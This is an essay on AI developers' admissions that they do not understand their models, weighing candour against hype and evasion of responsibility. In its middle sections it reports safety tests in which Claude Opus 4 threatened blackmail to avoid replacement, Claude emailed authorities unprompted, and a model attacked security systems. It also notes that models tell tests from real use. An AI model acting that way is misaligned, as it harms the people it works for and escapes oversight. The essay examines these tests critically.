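# When AI developers say they do not understand their models: candour, hype, or a way to avoid responsibility

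## What developers say they do not know

Companies that build the most capable AI models often say publicly that they do not fully understand how those models work or what the models will do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both made such statements. In such an admission of ignorance, a developer concedes that it does not understand, cannot predict or cannot explain something about its own model. Some people take these admissions as honest warnings. Others see them as advertising, an attempt to shift blame from the company to the machine, or a substitute for safety work. People disagree partly because developers are not all admitting the same thing.

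On 1 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026) reports that he also said in the post that caution was warranted and that OpenAI would soon launch its next model, Astra.

Altman had made a similar-sounding concession two years earlier, on 30 May 2024, when he spoke by video link to AI for Good, the annual Geneva conference of the UN's telecommunications agency (Keaten and Chan, *OpenAI’s Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit*). The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, asked whether OpenAI could yet see what goes on inside its models. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote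 interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Thompson then asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can follow rules and explain their thinking when asked. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized."

The 2024 remark, made in Geneva, was about how AI models work internally, while the 2026 remark was about how they will affect the world. The later remark is hard to deny. Even an engineer who knew exactly how a locomotive worked could have truthfully said that nobody fully understood the consequences of the railway. The Geneva remark is narrower and more informative, because researchers can check it.

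### Why trained models are opaque

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Large models have billions or trillions of weights. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms it, and the last layer gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. A programmer who writes payroll software decides each step of the calculation and can trace a wrong payslip to a line of code, but nobody writes a language model that way.

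The weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and scores its guess of the next word at each position. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, without anyone deciding what that weight should stand for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

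In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further on chosen examples, then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct piece of mathematics. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, explained to readers in a discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the common line that chatbots "just predict the next word" is therefore a simplification. The model still produces one word at a time, but the goal of this later training is different from predicting the next word.

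A developer knows its model's architecture, the data it collected and the goal it trained for, and it can print out every weight. But it lacks a usable description of which weights produced a particular answer, and of whether they would produce the same answer if the question changed a little. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." The *International AI Safety Report* attributes the difficulty of explaining these behaviours to how models spread information across many neurons, which makes it hard for researchers to isolate the part responsible.

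A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot see or do not understand. An OpenAI model can be a black box both to the company, which can look at every number inside it and still not understand it, and to members of the public, who usually cannot look inside it at all.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ widely from what it computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately.

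This weakens Altman's comparison with the brain, which relied partly on being able to ask for reasons. The comparison is not absurd, since people also misreport their own reasoning. But if a model's account of itself may be wrong, the argument for releasing it depends mostly on his other claim, that developers know from testing how it behaves.

### Four kinds of admission

The account above explains one kind of admission, that developers do not know how their models work internally. Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do," and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same in a 2025 essay on interpretability. OpenAI had earlier described its understanding of how language models work internally as "still very limited" in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Fortune (2025) lists some practical consequences: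 researchers find it hard to predict when a model will confidently state something false, and do not know why some tricks for getting round its safeguards work better than others.

A developer may also not know what its finished model can do. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected users, on security tasks. Yet *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that in about a month of tests the model found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, using skills that arose from its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. OpenAI suspected that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules, but needed further evaluations, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), before it concluded that the model had. Developers can reduce this kind of ignorance by running the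 right tests, even if they don't understand how the model works internally.

Tests, though, only record what a model did under test conditions. OpenAI built traps in which a model given a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI added that these figures describe the test conditions, without its cyber safeguards, and not normal use. That caution was sensible, since the *International AI Safety Report* finds that results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before letting it work more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for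 Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which draws on Anthropic's own documents. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that one of the main tools for checking models for misbehaviour is becoming less effective. Given this evidence, "extremely well characterized" seems too strong, at least for the newest systems.

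Altman's sentence of September 2026 is an admission about AI's effects on society. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar one from that March, when Altman said at an investors' conference that nobody knows what to do about AI's effect on the balance between labour and capital. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) quotes Pachocki's worry that "no one is prepared for the consequences" of fast progress. Interpretability research would not settle any of these matters. OpenAI's statement that it cannot explain its own model is informative because few people are better placed to explain it, but the company has no special authority on the future of wages.

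News coverage combines these admissions. A September 2026 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series quotes Altman's line on consequences as part of its evidence that companies do not fully understand their models. TechRadar's headline described "a model so powerful that we may never fully understand it," partly in response to a report that Astra's reasoning would be hard to read. *The scariest AI reality*, a 2025 column in the same Axios series, presents models' internal mechanisms, an unexplained rise in false answers and the possible capabilities of future models as illustrations of one "Great Unknown." This coverage gives readers the impression of a single mystery, although the gaps differ in size and a few weeks of testing might narrow some of them.

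### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three reasons why a machine learning system may be opaque to people. A company or government may deliberately keep its workings secret. The public may lack the technical knowledge to follow them, since reading code is a specialist skill and publishing it directly helps few people. The system may also be too large and complex for even an expert with full access to understand.

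Philosophers still use the scheme. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on it and distinguishes opacity in practice, where there is too much to work through, from opacity in principle, where understanding may be beyond any human. The paper holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Their size makes opacity in practice easy to accept, but it isn't enough to establish opacity in principle. OpenAI's researchers trained small models to use very few connections, then isolated the handful of parts that decide whether a piece of code should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Those parts did the job alone, and the model failed without them. This is a long way from explaining a commercial chatbot, but it is evidence against the idea that such networks are inherently unexplainable.

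Burrell's sources of opacity matter here because they call for different remedies. A law can address secrecy by compelling disclosure, and teachers, journalists and auditors can make up for missing expertise. Complexity can be addressed only by doing research or building something simpler. A chief executive who says that nobody understands the model is talking about complexity, so listeners who complained about secrecy will reasonably feel that the answer did not address their complaint.

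Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Transparency is a company's disclosure of what it already knows, such as its training data, the instructions it gives the model, its test results and its incidents. A developer can achieve either without the other. If it published its weights, data and code, many more people could try to explain the network, but the network would be just as hard to explain. It could also make a great advance in interpretability and keep the results to itself.

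The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same distinction, separating gaps in scientific understanding from "information asymmetries", and observes that the asymmetries would remain even if scientists closed the gaps. Developers know what data they used and what safety problems arose during development, but they do not publish much of this. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as trade secrets and security, but withholding information can also hide the use of unlicensed data. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio makes the point more sharply in *The Black Box Myth* (2025), responding to Altman's remark in Geneva that we know people can follow rules even though we cannot see into their brains. Salvaggio replies that outsiders do not know what rules the models follow because companies decided not to tell them, and that this "is not a black box" problem.

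### What a speaker intends and what a statement does

Critics accuse developers who make these admissions of hype, mystification or safety-washing, which are easy to confuse. Hype makes a product seem more powerful or promising than the evidence supports. Mystification presents something as mysterious when people can explain it or chose it. Safety-washing means gaining a reputation for safety through words or research that do little to make a system safer. A plain, true statement that nobody can trace a particular answer through a trillion weights is none of these, but it becomes mystification when a company gives it as the answer to a question about which books it trained its model on.

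A warning about a model's extreme capability also advertises that capability, whatever the speaker's motive. In the week of the September post, Altman told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters," and also promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon." Days later, according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*, he told would-be founders that Astra gave them "genius-level employees in every area of expertise." None of this shows that the warning was insincere, and the post itself described being both excited and anxious. Salvaggio's argument depends on separating motive from effect. He grants that Amodei speaks accurately about the inner workings of models, but objects that talk of black boxes makes the systems seem more mysterious than they are and helps to sell them.

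Such an admission can also make the developer look bad. When Altman said in 2025 that GPT-5 scared him, TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* called this an odd way to sell a product, and said that building something it did not fully understand made OpenAI look "either reckless or incompetent." One writer's reaction proves little about customers in general, but it does show that nobody can infer the commercial effect of an admission from its wording.

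People who argue about these statements disagree over how much about the models is unknown, and how much companies know but do not disclose. They also disagree over who benefits when a developer says it does not know, and whether having said so beforehand excuses anyone when a model does harm.

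## The view that talk of mystery is hype

Critics who call admissions of ignorance hype usually argue, in some form, that when a company says its model did something nobody there expected, people take the surprise as a sign that the model has a mind, or at least great power. On this view, people then admire a lack of control that would count as a defect in almost any other product.

The critics object to the step from "we cannot explain this" to "this is powerful", which does not follow even if the company is telling the truth. A plumber who cannot work out why a boiler rattles has learned nothing about how good the boiler is. Salvaggio writes that without awe, a lack of control over a technology simply "makes it a shoddy system."

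### Google and the Bengali claim

The critics' best-documented example comes from Google. In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a senior vice president, James Manyika, about Bard, the company's new chatbot. According to the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley said in his narration that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody had expected. His example was a Google program that adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know." Manyika said that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali."

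Pichai then described part of the technology as a "black box" and said "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong." Pelley asked why Google had released something it did not fully understand. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either." Altman made a similar comparison in Geneva a year later.

Pichai's remark covered mistakes as well as successes, and CBS found that Bard had recommended five economics books that did not exist. But Pelley went straight from the black box to a story Bard had written about infertility and miscarriage, and wondered whether the box was the source of something "so disarmingly human." CBS even presented the invented books as an example of a "very human trait, error with confidence." The Google executives did less than CBS to make Bard seem human. Manyika said "There's nobody there" behind Bard's words, and explained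 that it predicts likely next words.

The program was PaLM, the language model underneath Bard. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out on Twitter that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali in its training data. BuzzFeed News gives the paper's figure as 0.026%. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so even that small share comes to about 200 million tokens. A separate count is consistent with this figure. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found 826,933 passages of Bengali in the training data, which would make the average passage about 245 tokens long, well under their method's limit of 2,048.

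A Google spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, but that Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions, and that it had picked up those abilities "on its own." This is a fair defence of Google's part in the broadcast, since the words "not trained to know" were CBS's.

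Pichai had gone further at Google's 2022 developer conference, where he demonstrated PaLM and said that it "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English." That was wrong. Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, used software to find passages in PaLM's training data that mixed languages, then to match sentences in those passages with their translations. They found more than 30 million matches across 44 languages, including 43,046 between Bengali and English. Such software makes errors, but Pichai's claim would be true only if every Bengali-English match was wrong. The French matches, at least, seem to have been mostly sound, since a translation system trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the same amount of standard translation data.

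Their tests also bear on the claim about "all of Bengali", which Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had called "unscoped, unsubstantiated", asking how Google had tested it. When the researchers asked PaLM to translate English sentences into Bengali with the usual prompt, it answered in Bengali only 66.5% of the time. The rate rose to 99.5% when they wrote each language's name in that language, and to 100% with five worked examples. Manyika was right that a little prompting made a large difference, but the claim about "all of Bengali" does not follow from that.

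PaLM did not teach itself Bengali from nothing, but the translations it had seen account for only part of how such models translate. Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations, and scored them on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Removing those passages cut a one-billion-weight model's average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1. With eight billion weights the loss was only two or three points, and PaLM itself had 540 billion. An eight-billion-weight model trained on almost nothing but English still scored 17.3, against 24.0 for one trained on the full mixture.

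AIwire (2023) reports that Mitchell suspected Google really did not understand its system and had an incentive not to. *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (Bjarnason, 2023) quotes Bender making a similar point, that anyone who creates "ignorance about the training data" will of course find the system's performance surprising. This criticism is more damaging than a charge of lying because it holds even if the surprise was sincere. Pichai could have been wrong simply because nobody had checked the training data, and Google's own researchers showed a year later that it could be checked.

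### Words with two meanings

Post's defence depends on what "trained" means. An engineer can say that Google did not train PaLM to translate, meaning that nobody set translation as a training task, but a television viewer who hears that it was "not trained to know" Bengali will assume that its training data contained no Bengali.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) analyse this kind of slippage in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. A polysemous word has several related meanings. They call polysemy strategic when speakers gain from a word's everyday meaning and can retreat to a narrow technical one if challenged. They call the AI version "glosslighting". One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers who introduced the method left open whether the network was really reasoning, but they wrote in their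 title that it "Elicits Reasoning". Another example is "agent", which suggests somebody with intentions but often means a program that calls a language model repeatedly, using other software as it goes, until it reaches a stopping point.

The term "black box" can be treated the same way. Engineers use it to mean a large set of numbers whose combined effect they cannot trace, but a listener may imagine a mind inside making decisions. Bender complained in 2023 that "emergent properties" had become the respectable way to say "artificial general intelligence", meaning a hypothetical machine that could learn by itself and outperform people.

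LaCroix and colleagues hold speakers responsible for the misunderstanding, without accusing them of meaning to deceive, because it is foreseeable and brings funding, publicity and investment. This charge is easier to establish than intent to deceive, but it also applies to careful speakers, since almost any public sentence about AI will mislead somebody. The plainer language that LaCroix and colleagues recommend can mislead too. They observe that programmers once called unintended behaviour a "bug", while developers now call it "misalignment". "Bug" is less grand, but it wrongly suggests that a trained network contains a faulty line of code.

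### The blackmail test

Salvaggio opens *The Black Box Myth* with a test of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair.

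Salvaggio finds nothing mysterious in this, because the testers had written a story with a threat, a secret and an obvious next move, and the model continued it. Anthropic had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and 84% of its responses described blackmail. Salvaggio compares this with another Anthropic scenario, about a trial of an invented drug called Zenavex, in which the testers told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience. Claude wrote emails to the government and the news site ProPublica reporting that researchers had covered up patients' deaths.

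Salvaggio argues that the model made no moral choice in either story, though the same model looks wicked in one and noble in the other. In both cases the prompt steered it towards a certain kind of text. "The black box is about statistics, not ethics," he writes. Nobody can say exactly how training produced the correlations in the model's weights that link one piece of text to another, and Salvaggio thinks this is the only unknown.

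Salvaggio attributes much else that seems mysterious to design. Elon Musk promised that the chatbot Grok would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. Salvaggio traces Grok's distinctive character to a line in its hidden instructions, which told it to provide "truthful and based insights". Companies also choose the training data, the standards for judging that data, and any changes to a user's text before the model receives it. In a newsletter about the essay, Salvaggio says that we know why models write what they do, because "it's the data", that we lack only the precise mechanism, and that the industry turns this mystery into a myth about itself.

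He is right that the test is little guide to how often Opus 4 would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. Anthropic itself reported that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when the scenario allowed them. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought the model had planned the blackmail unprompted. But Anthropic published the details that make the result less eerie, and Salvaggio credits the company as the source of the fact that the model had only two options. Journalists also disclosed the staging. Fortune (2025) called the scenario fictional, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described the emails as fictional.

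A staged scenario can also reveal a tendency that a model's makers did not intend, just as engineers learn about a car from a staged crash. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when the replacement shared its values, and more often when the emails implied that it did not. Salvaggio could answer that a character with more at stake has a stronger motive, so a model continuing a story would behave in the same way. But that would not explain why Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than Anthropic's earlier models, as eWeek reports. "It's the data" explains why blackmail was available as a plot, but not why one model chose it more often than another, or why Opus 4 chose it in 84% of runs rather than 30%.

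It also matters less whether the model decides or merely continues a pattern once it can act. Salvaggio notes that Claude had an email account in the Zenavex scenario and used it. A threat is just as bad for the engineer who receives it if a statistical process wrote it. The test gives no reason to think that Opus 4 feared being shut down, but Salvaggio's statement that "We know how that part works" goes beyond what anyone had shown.

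### When the mysterious system works

The "shoddy system" objection is less persuasive when a system does its job very well, which is the case Campolo and Crawford (2020) discuss in *Enchanted Determinism*. The title is their name for talk that presents deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as magical and beyond present science, yet able to detect the truth about people with unprecedented accuracy. They start from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern science had disenchanted the world by making everything calculable in principle. Deep learning is pure calculation, but its builders cannot fully explain why it succeeds, and so the language of magic has returned.

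Their first example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporter for *Wired* called one of its moves beautiful and wrote that machines were now capable of "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo had trained on a huge collection of past games and was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale no human player could match. This is a useful corrective to "genius", but it doesn't explain what was special about the move, since AlphaGo produced its ordinary moves by optimisation too.

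Campolo and Crawford's second and clearer example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who trained software to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. It was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the study offered an accuracy score in place of an explanation. Nobody could say what the software had detected, and this made the finding sound deeper when it should have made people more cautious. The software might, for instance, have picked up how people choose to present themselves on a dating site.

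Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, take up the idea and describe claims to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. Campolo and Crawford are less accusing in the original paper, where they say that marketing does not account for all of this talk, because experts, critics and the public share it. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying of deep learning that "it's still a kind of magic", and cite two 2017 research papers whose authors conceded that they lacked a theory of why neural networks work so well. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, criticised the field as alchemy. A reproach to colleagues, or the opening of a technical paper, is hard to see as advertising. The paper that gave the hype argument one of its best-known terms therefore also provides good evidence that some of the ignorance is real.

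### Who gains from the wonder

Critics can spread hype as well. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. Vice introduced a podcast about the idea by citing the fear that a future AI will fire all the nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips, and suggested that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something." *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) also complains that supposed critics of AI repeat its makers' grandiose claims. A campaigner who warns that Opus 4 schemes to save its own life is describing the model as an enthusiast would.

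This is good advice to critics about which premises to check, but it does not show that the premises are false. Campaigners against the hydrogen bomb, for example, also accepted its makers' largest claims about what it could do.

In a passage of *The AI Con* (2025) quoted by Ethics Unwrapped (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list who profits from AI hype. They say companies and investors make money by selling the technology, while others use the excitement as cover for taking data. Employers replace secure jobs with worse ones, and people who want to spend less on public services can pretend that cheap automated systems are an adequate substitute. They also call the loudest AI doomers "equally hype-tastic".

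Their list covers the interests that hype in general serves, and professed ignorance serves some of them better than others. An employer who wants to replace staff needs the software to seem dependable, and it hardly helps if the maker says it cannot tell why the software gets things wrong. A company that wants to appear to be working at the limits of what is possible may gain more, though a list of motives is not evidence that mystery attracts buyers.

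Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models describe the source of their systems' capabilities as mysterious. She argues that claims about capabilities extrapolate from scores on a limited set of tests. Without a theory of how a system gets its answers, testers may be mistaking a program that outputs likely words for one that reasons, in which case there would be no capability to explain. This is a serious objection to a claim that rests on test scores and a word like "reasoning", but it has much less force where people can check the result directly. For example, the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found in widely used software were real, regardless of whether the process that found them is called reasoning.

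### One false mystery

The Bengali episode is a reason to ask what was in the training data and the prompt whenever a model is said to have surprised its makers. But it does not show that other claims of mystery are false. Pichai's claim about parallel sentences concerned the contents of a dataset, which researchers could search. When Amodei says that Anthropic does not understand how its models work, he is talking about what the weights do, and searching the training data would not settle that. Anthropic's researchers had to look inside the network to learn how Claude added numbers.

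Salvaggio accepts this but objects to how Amodei uses the idea elsewhere. In *The Scaling Era*, a book of interviews, Dwarkesh Patel asks Amodei why the universe is organised so that "big blobs of compute", applied to enough varied data, produce something intelligent. Amodei answers that "we still don't have a satisfying explanation for it." Salvaggio calls this faith, because he sees no evidence that compute and data have ever produced something intelligent.

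Patel's question was grand, and people can argue about whether "intelligent" was the right word, but Amodei's answer was more modest. Developers can measure how much a network improves when they add data and computing power, whatever they call the result, and he was saying that nobody has a good theory of why it improves. The researchers whom Campolo and Crawford quote had no chatbot to sell when they made much the same admission years earlier.

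## The view that claimed unknowability shields companies from responsibility

A company can truthfully say it does not understand its model and still benefit if people then stop holding it responsible for what the model does. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who holds a chair at the Institute for Advanced Study, has built a theory around this possibility. As acting head of the White House science office under President Biden, she led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles. Since March 2025 she has lectured on what she calls algorithmic agnotology, the use of technical complexity to keep the public ignorant and companies unaccountable.

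### Manufactured ignorance

In *Agnotology*, the historian Robert Proctor (2008) used the title word for both the cultural production of ignorance and the study of it. One of his epigraphs comes from a 1969 internal memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson: "Doubt is our product." The US Surgeon General had concluded five years earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. The industry could not refute this, but it could persuade smokers that the matter was still open. Kourany and Carrier (2020) explain in *Science and the Production of Ignorance* that scholars in this tradition treat ignorance as more than the state that precedes knowledge, because people also create it, for example by blocking access to information or spreading misinformation.

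In an April 2025 lecture in Seattle, Alondra Nelson argued that large AI companies follow the pattern of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, according to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (2025). In the abstract, published in Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), she accuses them of using technical detail to obscure, disclosing information selectively, and deliberately presenting AI's limitations "as mysterious rather than systemic." The last accusation concerns admissions of ignorance. When a chatbot invents a book, for instance, its maker can describe this as a strange event inside a black box rather than as a result of the company's decisions to train a program to produce plausible text and then sell it as a source of facts.

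Nelson makes the central charge in her abstract for a lecture a year later, in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026). She distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more research could reduce, from stochastic uncertainty, which is inherent and so can't be removed by research. She says AI companies blur the two, and that this "presents strategic opacity as technical inevitability."

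Language models usually pick among likely words at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and nobody can predict which one will come. But anyone with access can run the prompt many times and count the results. Anthropic could not have said what Claude Opus 4 would do on the next run of its blackmail test, but it could report how often the model chose blackmail. Chance does not explain why the model chose it that often. The reason lies in the weights and the training, and researchers may one day find it. Very little of what developers say they do not know is therefore stochastic in Nelson's sense. A listener who hears that these systems are "inherently unpredictable" may take this to mean that nothing about their behaviour can be predicted, when chance only limits the prediction of individual answers.

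Her two terms leave out a simpler case, in which the company already knows the answer and has not told anyone. *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message*, one viewer's summary of the lecture as Nelson gave it at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, gives the examples of unpublished research, internal monitoring logs and the findings of red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The company could publish these without doing any more research.

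### How much of the opacity is a strategy?

In an essay on AI and social science, Nelson (2026, *Field Theory*) describes opacity as "not necessarily intrinsic to the tools themselves" and as a result of commercial decisions to deploy systems that companies do not fully understand and seldom open to scrutiny. She calls opacity a political and economic strategy, and says that systems are hard to examine because opacity is profitable, not because complexity makes transparency impossible.

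This conflates a company's decision to withhold information with its decision to sell a system before anyone understands it. The network would be just as hard to explain if the company had kept it in the laboratory, but the public now has to live with that difficulty because the company sold it. In the same essay, Nelson accepts that some of the ignorance is real, since machine learning systems can produce results their developers did not anticipate.

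She offers less support for the word "strategy", citing only her own lecture of March 2025 in that passage. Two exchanges already described do fit her account. Interviewers asked Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman about their companies' decisions to release models that the companies did not fully understand, but both men began their answers with how little anyone understands the human mind or brain. That could be a practised evasion, or just the comparison that comes to mind when an interviewer mentions black boxes.

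Nelson is not always so accusing. In the podcast *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she and the Oxford ethicist Caroline Green discuss companies that released a product and then said it was so dangerous that it might make humanity extinct. Nelson blames competition and a "lack of self-awareness on the part of well-meaning scientists." Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the framing is deliberate. It fits better with the weaker claim that companies have little reason to clear up a confusion that benefits them, and that claim needs no evidence about anyone's intentions.

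### Blaming the computer

The worry is older than modern AI. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to them. She started from Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. Accountable people then step forward to answer for the harm. Each barrier makes part of this harder. When many people build a system, it is hard to say who caused the harm. When everyone regards bugs as inevitable, it is hard to say that anyone was at fault. Software firms use their terms of service to refuse liability. And people use the computer as a scapegoat when a person should answer for the harm.

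A computer can cause harm, but it cannot apologise, pay compensation or be ashamed. People still readily see computers as agents. In interviews for *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995), 83% of 29 computer science students attributed decisions or intentions to computers. In *Week 6’s AI News*, a Dutch blog post about Nelson's term, Felienne describes a hotel employee who told her that he could not change her booking because the system would not let him. She adds that developers can likewise protest that they don't understand the algorithm, but that this does not absolve them.

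An admission of ignorance is closer to the excuse about bugs than to scapegoating. The developer usually says that surprises come with this kind of product, not that the model is guilty. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* observes that the inevitability of bugs gave people "an excuse of sorts to stop worrying about faulty software generally." The newer excuse is better, because a programmer can in principle find and fix a bug, while nobody can do that for most of what a neural network does. It also makes scapegoating easier, because if nobody can say why the model acted as it did, the model begins to look like the only party in charge.

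Nissenbaum's argument applies whether or not anyone is lying. As Cooper and colleagues put it, people may fail to step forward out of "genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance," and the person harmed gets no answer in either case.

### From ignorance to innocence

Companies need not claim in so many words that ignorance makes them blameless, since listeners can work it out for themselves. Written out in full, the argument would go like this:

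1. We do not understand how our model works.
2. If we do not understand how it works, we could not have foreseen this harm.
3. Nobody is to blame for a harm that they could not have foreseen.
4. So we are not to blame for this harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The first premise is true, or nearly true, of every large language model.

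The second is false as a general rule, because people can often predict what a thing will do without knowing how it works. A farmer who knows no chemistry can foresee that rat poison will hurt the dog. Nelson mentions young people who became attached to chatbots, which she says led in some cases to suicide or self-harm. Nelson and Green think developers could have anticipated that people would turn to a chatbot for company or therapy, because these are very human things to do. Someone who knows something about teenagers could predict this without understanding neural networks.

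A developer could make the narrower claim that nobody could have foreseen this particular reply to this particular user. That is probably true, but blame seldom requires foreseeing the harm in such detail. A driver who sets off with ice all over the windscreen cannot foresee which pedestrian he will hit, but truthfully telling the court that he never saw her would not excuse him.

The case of the driver also shows what is wrong with the third premise as it applies here. The premise focuses on the moment of harm, when the model did something unexpected and it was too late to prevent it. But the company had acted earlier, when it released a model that it knew it did not understand, and it may well have said so in public. Ignorance is a good excuse for people who are unaware of it, but this company knew and went ahead, so its ignorance is part of what it has to justify.

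A company may be able to justify releasing a model it does not understand. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and patients were better off for it. Releasing the model is still a decision, but the lack of understanding does not automatically make it a bad one. Critics also have to ask how well the company tested the model, what it warned people about, who could have been hurt, and whether it could have started with fewer users or waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who was at fault, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what a person is obliged to do. Ignorance may reduce a company's fault, but it usually increases its obligations, because a company that cannot predict its model has more reason than others to test it,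 watch it and keep the means to withdraw it.

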